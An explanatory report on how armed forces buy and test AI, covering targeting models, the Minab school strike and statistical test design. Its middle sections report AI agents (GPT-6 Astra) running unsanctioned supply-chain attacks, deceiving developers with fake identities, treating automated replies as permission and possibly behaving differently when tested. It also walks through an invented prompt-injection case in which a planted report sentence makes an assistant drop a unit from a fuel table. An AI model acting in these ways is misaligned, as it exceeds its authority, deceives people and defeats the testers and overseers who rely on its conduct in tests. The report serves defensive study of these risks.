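The empty place in the table does not mean that military models rarely make mistakes. A tank missing from a list of targets may go unnoticed, whereas a boat adrift is obvious to everyone nearby. Finding a model's errors also requires someone to compare its output with the truth, and armed forces keep such comparisons secret when they make them. The best public measurements of errors on military tasks still come from research trials, such as the RAND experiments with the Jeep, which did not use a fielded system.

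### Buying AI before testing it

Models may also go without proper tests because of how governments buy them. For its April 2026 audit, the GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. Four of the purchases were at the Pentagon, and the rest were at the departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, described early testing and continuous evaluation as a challenge.

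Some purchases began without specific requirements for the AI, because a company offered a product before the agency had decided what it needed. The agency can still try the product, but it has nothing to compare the results with until it writes its own requirements. If it writes them after a demonstration, it may be tempted to ask only for what the product can already do.

Agencies also sometimes buy AI as a service, in which the company runs the system and continuously supplies its output. This spares the buyer the work of running a model, but it could let the company change the model without the buyer noticing. The buyer's earlier tests would then apply to a version no longer in use. A contract can prevent this by requiring notice of each change and giving the buyer the right to test the new version.

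Agencies could copy such terms from each other if they kept track of which ones worked. The GAO found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including those about testing requirements and data rights, because their policies did not require it. All four, including the Pentagon, agreed to change their policies. The thirteen purchases were mostly civilian and are too few to show how common these problems are.

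## What do general-purpose models and agents add to the risk?

If a supplier changes a vehicle detector, the army can run the same labelled photographs through the old and new versions and compare the errors. It has no such fixed test for an assistant. One officer uses the assistant to summarise fuel reports, another to translate a message, and a third to write code for a stores database, and good results on one task are weak evidence about the others. A detector that must handle six types of vehicle, four seasons and five heights has 120 combinations to cover. An assistant with 20 tasks, ten kinds of document and five tools has 1,000 before anyone varies the wording of a request, and its users will think of tasks that the testers did not. (The numbers are invented.)

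Developers also replace these models every few months, and behaviour can change greatly from one version to the next. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates models, asked several of them to mark military targets in satellite pictures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, while Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, did so in 92%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Over the same period xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. An army that had relied on tests of the older Claude would have badly misjudged the newer one. Vals' researchers link the change in Claude to a January 2026 document in which Anthropic set out how its models should behave, and which they say dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. This is only a guess, since much else changed between the two versions.

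The Pentagon wants new frontier models in use within 30 days of release. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an essay on AI targeting and the law of war, argues that armed forces have adopted language models far faster than anyone can test them for real conditions.

### From office work to target lists

The roughly three million people who can use GenAI.mil do jobs that have little in common. In May 2026 the Pentagon also cleared eight suppliers to provide AI on its classified networks, where a leak or a wrong answer could do more damage. Having eight suppliers makes it easier to drop one but also gives testers more models to check.

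The most serious known use is in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in radar, video and satellite images. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, the system's models classify objects and give each detection a confidence score. Once someone has formally identified a target, the platform recommends weapons and ways to strike it. An officer reviews these recommendations before authorising a strike.

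For years the AI in Maven consisted mainly of detectors. They helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 US air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command told Bloomberg that a person checked every step that involved AI. She also said that in exercises in late 2023, software that recommended the order of attack or the best weapon "frequently fell short" of people.

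By the time the US attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven also contained Claude, a language model. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Futurism reports that the New York Times' sources described a more modest role, in which Claude helped to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts could describe the same work, since a point of interest becomes a target only when somebody accepts it. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

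If an officer took ten minutes to check each suggestion, 1,000 suggestions would take about 167 hours, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift, which a large headquarters could manage. Catching a mistake depends more on what information the officers can compare the suggestion with, since looking again at the same old photograph adds very little.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two days before the war began, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing in public about what Claude could do for the military. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* quotes a 26 February statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, within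 limits set by the law and its own rules.

In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and government officials have since disagreed about the company. According to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios on 1 September that "we trust Anthropic", and two days later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company remained a supply chain risk for defence.

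The Pentagon is reasonably worried that a company could object to how its model is used. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that its maker will not object halfway through, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Anthropic can reply that a manufacturer knows its product's limits, and that nobody accuses an aircraft company of interfering in strategy when it states a maximum speed. This reply applies to autonomous weapons, where Amodei's objection was about reliability and tests could in principle resolve it, but not to mass surveillance, which people could object to even if a model did it very reliably.

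"Supply chain risk" usually means the danger that an adversary will tamper with a product through its supplier. Here the risk was that the supplier would say no. That is a real form of dependence, but better inspection of Claude would not have helped. The Pentagon would have needed a second model that it had already tested inside Maven, with the same instructions, documents and tools, so that it could switch during a war without relying on an untested replacement.

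A customer depends on its supplier even when the two are on good terms. The supplier decides when to retire a model and how to train the next one, and it may make those decisions for the sake of its civilian customers. The change in how readily Claude would mark targets affected anyone who had built a product on it, whether or not they had asked for it.

### A report with an instruction inside it

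Any assistant that works with documents is open to prompt injection. A harmless, invented example shows the steps.

A supply officer asks an assistant which of 20 units need fuel this week. The assistant fetches a report from each unit. An adversary has broken into the email account of a contractor who compiles one of these reports and has added an instruction to the report for anyone preparing a summary to omit the 4th Transport Company because its figures are under revision. The software joins the developer's general instructions, the officer's question and all 20 reports into one text and passes it to the model. The model writes a table of 19 units. The officer, who has no reason to count them, approves the deliveries, and the 4th Transport Company gets no fuel.

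The adversary did not need access to the model or the officer's computer. Antivirus software would have found nothing, because the attack was an ordinary English sentence in the report. Data poisoning must happen during training, but this attack works on a model that has not been tampered with and can start with the next document the model processes.

The weakness comes from how a language model works. It takes the whole text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and calculates the probability of each possible next token:

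$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The officer's question and the adversary's sentence are both among the tokens the model conditions on, and they go through the same calculation. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the developer and the user. But the model learns that priority from examples, just as a detector learns what a tank looks like, so it can fail on text unlike the examples.

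Ordinary software can avoid the problem by receiving commands and data separately. A well-written database program, for example, treats a customer's name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate place for data. Developers cannot simply train it to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them, such as notes on how to fill in a form. The planted sentence might also have been true, in which case leaving the unit out could have been right. A careful clerk would probably have telephoned the unit, or at least told the officer about the gap.

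The best protection would be a few lines of ordinary code that compare the table with a list of the 20 units. That would catch the missing company, but not a planted sentence that halved its fuel request. A filter that searches reports for planted instructions would catch some attacks, but if the filter is a language model, the adversary can try to fool it too. Limiting what the assistant can do also helps. If it can only draft a table, the officer has a chance to notice the error, whereas an agent that can place orders might cancel the delivery before anyone looks.

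### Secrets in harmless documents

An assistant can also reveal a secret that is not written in any of its documents. Imagine that an army wants to hide which of 16 battalions will leave for an exercise abroad, and in which of four weeks. That makes 64 possibilities. The assistant has access to a canteen order, a list of cancelled leave, a request for cold-weather boots, a dentist's schedule, a booking for railway wagons and a notice about a closed car park. None of them is secret. If each one rules out half of the remaining possibilities, the number left is

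$$64 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = 1$$

Real documents would overlap and some would be misleading, so the answer would seldom be this certain. But an adversary may gain a lot from narrowing 64 possibilities to three.

Intelligence analysts have always put fragments together like this, and armies sometimes classify a collection of documents even when each one is public. The labour involved was the main protection for the rest, since few people would read a dentist's schedule alongside a railway booking. An assistant can search thousands of such documents in minutes for anyone with an account. It may also reveal the answer by accident when an officer asks an innocent question about parking.

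Anthropic has studied a related skill, that of the "targeter", who finds particular people and things for an intelligence agency. It reports that models can work out where people are from fragmentary information, and it expects even models well short of the frontier to have intelligence and military uses. This work suggests that an adversary could use a commercial model on stolen or public documents, though it does not measure how often an army's own assistant would leak a secret.

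Normal access rules do not solve the problem, because they control access to each document separately, and in the example every user may open all six. The army could keep some collections apart, so that the assistant never searches canteen orders and railway bookings together, but this would make it less useful, because people want it largely for combining information from different places. Security staff could at least use logs of questions and answers to notice an account that keeps asking about one battalion. The Army's early NGC2 prototype would have had neither protection, because it gave every user all the data and kept no record of what they opened.

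### The Vals study

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published in November 2026 by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, describes three targeting tests. In the first, models marked targets in pictures from an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built it as a 3D scene with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, seen from almost 200 camera views. In the second, models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone pictures, and then saw the results of simulated strikes on the places they had reported. The third used real satellite pictures of Minab, in southern Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit that school on 28 February 2026.

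The study covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The models included Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The Minab pictures dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall that had separated the school from the complex for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. One picture also showed children in a playground, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The researchers asked for military targets to be marked with boxes or coordinates, and sometimes for no more than three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline.

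Each condition had 32 trials. With a plain request, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 (69%), which NDTV says was twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. When the researchers reframed the request in a way that made models less likely to refuse, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 23 trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. That difference could easily be chance. The rates for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 28%, 41% and 34%, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*.

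A model can avoid marking a school because it recognises the school, or because it refuses to mark anything. Refusal seems to explain much of OpenAI's perfect score, since in the second set of figures the same models marked the school in about a third of trials once they stopped refusing. An army would presumably want a model that does not refuse this work, so it could not rely on the perfect score.

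With 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's rate on the plain request runs from about 51% to 82%, assuming the trials were independent. A model that marked the school 9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never marking it in 32 trials. The larger uncertainty comes from testing only one school in one town. Opus 5.5 often made a terrible mistake on these pictures, but it would not necessarily mark 69% of schools. Some of the marks may also have come from drawing a loose box around the whole complex rather than mistaking the school for a barracks, but that error is no less dangerous for the children.

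The drone tests produced further errors. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene, and around ambulances and medical staff in others. In a series with simulated strikes, it refused to continue only after helping to identify two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The refusal itself would also worry a commander, because a model that stops partway through a series might do the same during a lawful mission.

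Vals tested commercial models, not a weapon system or versions that companies might supply to armed forces. It did not measure targeting accuracy in general, compliance with the law of armed conflict, or performance in real US military work. An Anthropic spokesperson said the study assessed image recognition, not a real operation. But Anthropic also called the results unacceptable and said it was developing more safeguards, as did OpenAI. Both companies said such uses of their public models broke their rules.

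Models of this size are still too slow and need too much computing power to steer most small drones. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals sees a more immediate risk that someone will use them to label large amounts of combat video as training data. A small, fast detector trained on those labels could learn that an ambulance is a target, and its developers might never trace the error back to the language model.

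### What is known about the strike on Minab

The Vals study provides no evidence about what caused the real strike, including whether Claude or any other model selected the school. The reported number of people killed, most of them children, ranges from more than 150 to more than 170. According to Știrile ProTV, Amnesty International's count of 156 is based on Iranian figures that nobody has independently verified.

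No official inquiry has published a finding on AI's role. According to the Arms Control Association, US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Futurism, citing another Times report, says investigators were asking whether AI models or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. Officials blamed "human error" in any case. In November the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

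Press reports disagree about how much AI mattered. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who think that the compound was probably on a list of targets the US had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have removed it had anyone identified it as a school. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times found two main failures: staff missed an intelligence analyst's years-old note about changes at the site, and the military's computer systems did not share information. According to IBTimes UK, Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, outdated pictures and "an overreliance on AI" all played a role, and that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

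These accounts are compatible. A person may have put the compound on the list long before Claude existed, and an officer in 2026 may still have trusted the entry more because it appeared on Maven's screen. That would be automation bias applied to an old human error. A more accurate model would not necessarily have prevented it, but a link between Maven and the analyst's note might have. Until the investigators publish their evidence, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the AI contributed.

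### Agents that go beyond their task

Agents add risk because they can act by themselves, whereas a wrong answer from an assistant does no harm until a person acts on it. In 2026, several agents attacked computers that their testers had not told them to attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The agent had to complete a cybersecurity exercise simulated entirely by language models, so its actions could not affect a real computer. AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

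GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An army that automated its approvals could have the same problem.

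After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The rate also applies only to one kind of exercise with the filters off, so it does not estimate how often Astra would attack someone during office work.

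OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious warnings for Astra, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one Astra case, the agent extracted a credential and used it to read private messages. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, so it may have found a situation in which Astra is unusually likely to break the rules, even if it breaks them less often elsewhere. A buyer who saw only one of these results could choose the wrong model for some purposes.

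Unauthorised actions have also happened outside simulations. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files, Help Net Security reports. During an AISI test that summer, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The test instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. But they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, an omission that AISI considers a possible cause, according to OpenAI. Clearer instructions would therefore help, but the September simulations suggest they would not be enough.

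The damage an agent can do also depends on its skill. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the research section of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the attack typically cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with the first model, and cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with the second. This time the models were told to break in, so the result measures ability and not disobedience. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a badly configured router made the attack easier. Even so, anyone who had tested only the first model would have overestimated the cost of an attack with the second by a factor of about two and a half.

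On a military network, an agent would often start with a valid account and permission to use several tools, so its first steps beyond its task might look like normal work. An adversary could try to cause those steps by planting a sentence in a report the agent reads. AISI suggests sandboxing agents (confining them to a closed part of a computer) and monitoring what they do, but warns that both measures may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

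## How is such a system tested, and what can a test prove?

The vehicle detector on a small reconnaissance drone is much easier to test than an agent, because it has one task and testers can count its errors. Even so, the usual air force test sequence does not suit it. The US Air Force traditionally checked a design against its specification in developmental tests, then ran operational tests, and then cleared the system for use. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full National Academies report that contains *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, found that this sequence had worked well for most weapons for 70 years but fails with AI. The report's committee was certain that a model in use will meet conditions missing from its training data. The owner therefore has to keep testing after fielding, and the Pentagon has since issued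 more detailed guidance on how to do this.

### From the requirement to the retest

Suppose an army wants the detector to find nine in ten armoured vehicles, with no more than two false alarms per hour. Before anyone can test this, the army also has to define what counts as finding a vehicle (one box in one frame, or a steady box for two seconds?) and what the opponent can do. It might assume an enemy who has nets, paint and decoys and has captured one drone, but has no access to the training data. The red team then knows what it may try, and the army has acknowledged that its tests will not cover poisoned data.

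The tests a system needs also depend on its purpose. The National Academies committee noted that a targeting system may need high precision, meaning that most of its reports are right, even if this lowers its recall, the share of real vehicles that it reports. Surveillance may need high recall, even if this lowers precision. A detector that passed its tests for reconnaissance therefore needs new tests before anybody uses it to guide a warhead.

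Developers normally divide their pictures into one set for training, one for tuning and one for checking the result. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests, adds a fourth set that testers never show to the developers. This prevents developers from overstating the detector's accuracy by accident, which they can easily do. Suppose they build 20 versions of the detector, each of which finds 90% of vehicles in the long run, and score each version on 400 vehicles. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will typically score about 93%. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they overstate its accuracy, which would be about 90% on fresh pictures.

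The fourth set must share no pictures with the others. For video this is not enough, because consecutive frames can show the same tank in the same field. It is better for testers to withhold all footage from some flights, and preferably all footage from some places. The manual also calls for some pictures unlike the training data and some faulty ones.

Next, the testers vary the conditions. They cannot try every combination of height, season and light, so they normally choose a spread of test points and estimate performance in between. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this tends to make AI look more predictable than it is, because the method assumes that performance changes smoothly from one point to the next. An aircraft's performance mostly does, and engineers know where it does not,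 such as near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a detector's performance will change abruptly. It might find 94% of vehicles with the sun at 20 degrees and again at 30, yet very few at 24 degrees.

The guidebook treats average and worst-case performance as separate questions that may need different methods. For the worst case, it recommends a search that uses each result to choose the next test. If the detector's scores dip slightly at 22 degrees, the testers try 23 and 24. Software can automate this search, but only with a simulator that the testers have good reason to trust, so someone should reproduce the worst cases with a real drone and tank.

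The red team attacks the detector at this stage, and soldiers then fly with it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that technical metrics may not correlate directly with operational performance. The gap can be large, as it was with the police cameras in Essex. According to the Department of Defense manual, testers should also find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Testers could have the same crews fly with and without the software's boxes, and add some wrong boxes without warning. Repeating the red team's best attacks here would also be worthwhile, because the National Academies committee found that nobody understood well how attacks affect people and AI working together. When an attack fools the detector, the crew might catch the error, or automation bias might lead them to accept it.

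The results should limit how the army uses the drone. If the detector finds 94% of vehicles in summer and 70% in snow, the army can forbid its use in snow. This limit is easy to state and enforce, but an order covering failures scattered across unrelated conditions is much harder to write. Engineers can add a watchdog, a separate program that switches the detector off when it operates outside set limits, but the watchdog also needs testing. The committee suggested deliberately provoking a failure, for example with a simulated backdoor attack, to see whether the watchdog detects it.

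Once the drone is in service, monitoring depends on getting data back from it. Commercial monitoring tools are often designed for a constant, fast connection, which the National Academies committee did not expect forward units to have. Some makers of self-driving cars reduce the amount of data they collect by recording mainly the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree. A drone could likewise keep the clips in which the crew reported a vehicle and the detector did not. This would leave out every vehicle that both of them missed, so the army would still need a random sample of the footage.

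The Department of Defense manual tells programme managers to decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests. Retraining the model should trigger them, as should compressing it to fit a smaller chip or installing a new camera. Even an update to the camera's software can cause distribution shift. The retest should include the old pictures, pictures of whatever prompted the change, and every attack that has worked before, since a repair can reopen an old weakness.

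### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the drone flies $n$ test missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the missions are independent, the chance of that clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

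| Trials without a failure | Failure rate the record supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | below 5% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| about 3,000 | below 0.1% |

Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Armies can run 3,000 trials on stored pictures overnight, but few could afford 3,000 flights over real tanks. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 5% from 59 to 93. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they carry on until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

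A detector that is allowed to miss one vehicle in ten can miss some vehicles in a test and still pass. Suppose the army hides 200 vehicles, one for each flight, and wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. It can then accept at most 12 misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 6% meets the requirement, but would pass this test only about 58% of the time. Failing the test would therefore not show that the detector is bad, because 200 vehicles are too few to reliably confirm that a detector this good meets the requirement.

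The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often the weakest part of a real test. If 200 clean flights took place on 20 days, and the weather decides whether the detector fails, the army has closer to 20 independent trials than 200. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 1.5%. Clean flights on 20 more days would lower it much more than another 200 clean flights in the same weather.

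### A trigger that random trials miss

These figures describe failures under the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a mark on a tank's turret triggers a backdoor, and the mark appears by chance in one of every ten million ordinary pictures. The chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 random trials is about 0.03%. The testers would need about 30 million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

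They would report that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and they would be right. On ordinary pictures, the backdoor causes a failure rate of only 0.00001%. But an enemy who knows the mark can paint it on every tank, and the detector will then miss all of them. Two different quantities are involved:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure}] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A}\, \Pr[\text{failure} \mid a]$$

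Random trials can estimate how likely the system is to fail under ordinary conditions. However many trials the army runs, they place no useful upper limit on the chance of failure when an opponent chooses the available action most likely to make it fail.

Testers cannot try every possible mark either. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. The National Academies committee called it "intractable" to test against all possible triggers. It recommended making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring systems for a fall in performance during use. Monitoring works best against attacks that harm the detector in general. It may not reveal a backdoor that makes the detector miss three marked tanks but find everything else.

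### What a red team adds

A red team is better than random trials at finding failures because it searches for them. Its members know that paint, shadow and netting have fooled detectors before, and they can refine an attempt that nearly works. If they find a pattern that hides a tank, that one result disproves a claim that the detector withstands such patterns, however high its average score.

If the red team finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret than a successful attack. The team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy would try, so the rule of three does not apply to them. The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on the team's skill, time and access, which is one reason SABER gives its red team months with each vehicle. A team that had the model's parameters for six months and found nothing has provided better evidence than one that had only a weekend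 and some paint, but neither has shown that the detector has no weaknesses.

An army can roughly estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by hiring two teams to search independently. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is likely to be too low because it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it would leave out a secret trigger that neither team had any hope of guessing.

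*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI governance, found that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks often weaken against new ones or against attackers who adapt. It recommends red teams that adapt too. A team that repeats last year's attacks on the repaired detector will measure only how well the developers fixed the flaws those attacks exposed. The army also needs people who know what the repair was and try to get round it.

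The National Academies committee added that models often perform worse on ordinary inputs after developers make them more robust, and that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on standard datasets. An army could harden its detector against a rare printed pattern and end up missing more tanks without the pattern. It can check for this by repeating the ordinary accuracy test after each repair.

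### Certified robustness

Mathematics can sometimes do what a red team cannot and rule out a whole class of attacks. A model is certifiably robust on a picture $x$ if someone can prove that no change up to a certain size $r$ alters its answer:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x') = f(x)$$

One way to obtain such a proof is randomised smoothing. An engineer makes thousands of copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If "tank" wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the vote. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the size of change that the proof covers as

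$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_1$ is a cautious (low) estimate of the winner's share of the vote, and $p_2$ is a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Because the shares come from random samples, the guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty. Other methods give exact proofs by tracing every possible change through the model, but they need far more computing power and restrict how engineers can build the model.

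Suppose a black-and-white picture has pixels that run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$. Then $r$ is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, so turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1. This is larger than $r$, so the guarantee does not cover it, nor does it cover a larger change such as a net over the turret. The detector may still be right after a one-pixel change, but the proof does not guarantee it.

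Researchers have also developed certificates for patches, which cover any change within a small area of the picture. Such changes are closer to what an enemy with a printer could make. The National Academies committee saw promise in these certificates. For years, certified methods had covered only narrow cases, reduced accuracy and needed a great deal of computing.

Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence research agency, argue that certificates do not yet provide security, even against changes within the stated size. A certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an enemy has already altered the picture so that the model answers "no tank", that wrong answer can be certified too. A broken detector that answers "no tank" to every picture would have every answer certified. The operator, who does not know the true answer, cannot tell from the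 certificate whether anyone has tampered with the picture.

They add that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to rule out attacks that won't work, and that owners may drop other protections because of a word like "guaranteed". Certificates of this kind don't cover backdoors or model theft, and they usually don't cover rotated images.

This is a strong argument against showing certificates to a drone operator as a sign of safety. It is a weaker argument against using them in the laboratory, where testers know which pictures contain tanks and can count those on which the detector is both right and certified. If two detectors are equally accurate, the one with the higher count is probably the better choice against small digital changes, but a tank crew can make larger changes with a net.

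### Models that recognise a test

Every method so far depends on the system behaving in a test as it would in use. AISI could not be sure of this with GPT-6 Astra, which may have recognised that its exercise was a simulation. A vehicle detector that processes one picture at a time receives few clues that it is being tested, but a language model may respond to invented company names, an empty mailbox or a task that resembles a published test. It could behave differently in a test without aiming to deceive anyone. If its developers rewarded careful behaviour mainly in exercises that looked artificial, it may have learned to be careful when a situation looks artificial.

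Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes only while a test was running. Programmers had written that rule, so investigators could find it in the code. In an AI model, an equivalent rule would be spread across millions or billions of parameters.

Suppose an agent exceeds its orders in 5% of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 95% of tests. Testers will see it exceed its orders in only $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, of trials. The chance of 299 clean trials is then $0.9975^{299}$, or about 47%, so nearly half the time the testers would conclude that the rate is below 1% when it is 5%. More trials of the same kind would eventually reveal some failures, but the measured rate would still be 20 times too low.

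Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building exercises from records of real work, with the typing errors and irrelevant emails left in. They can also show the model a mixture of real and test material and ask it which is which. If it does no better than guessing, the testers have less reason to worry, although it might still respond to cues that it does not report. The most direct check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in supervised real work. Letting an agent do real work on a military network carries some risk, so it would be sensible for the army to begin with tasks in which a mistake would do little harm.

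### The test system the Pentagon wants to buy

The Department of Defense gives the least guidance on testing these general-purpose models. Its manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, because methods for testing it were not mature. Its guidebook describes the discipline of testing such AI as "still in its infancy". *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the think tank CSIS, calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the rapid adoption of AI. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, another think tank, says the department has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

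In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies asked companies for a common test system called MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes two parts. One is a set of benchmarks based on government work, from unclassified to top secret. The other is an evaluation harness, software that connects to any supplier's model, runs the same tests on it and reports the scores. The harness has to work on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection.

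The system must measure how models perform when networks are slow or keep failing, and it must run attacks automatically. It must also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, because the buyers want to know whether the combination does better than either alone, according to the defence journalist Michael Peck. That comparison could be the most useful part. Suppose analysts find 80% of the vehicles in a set of pictures and a model finds 90%. If their misses were independent and the analysts accepted every correct suggestion, the pair would miss only $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2%. If the analysts often overruled the model when it was right, the pair could do worse than the model alone.

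Automated attacks would let the Pentagon check each new model quickly, but they mostly repeat known methods, so they suit retests better than the search for new flaws. Testers would also need to run each attack more than once, because a model's output varies between identical runs, as *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) points out. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction one time in ten would pass a single run 90% of the time, and testers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

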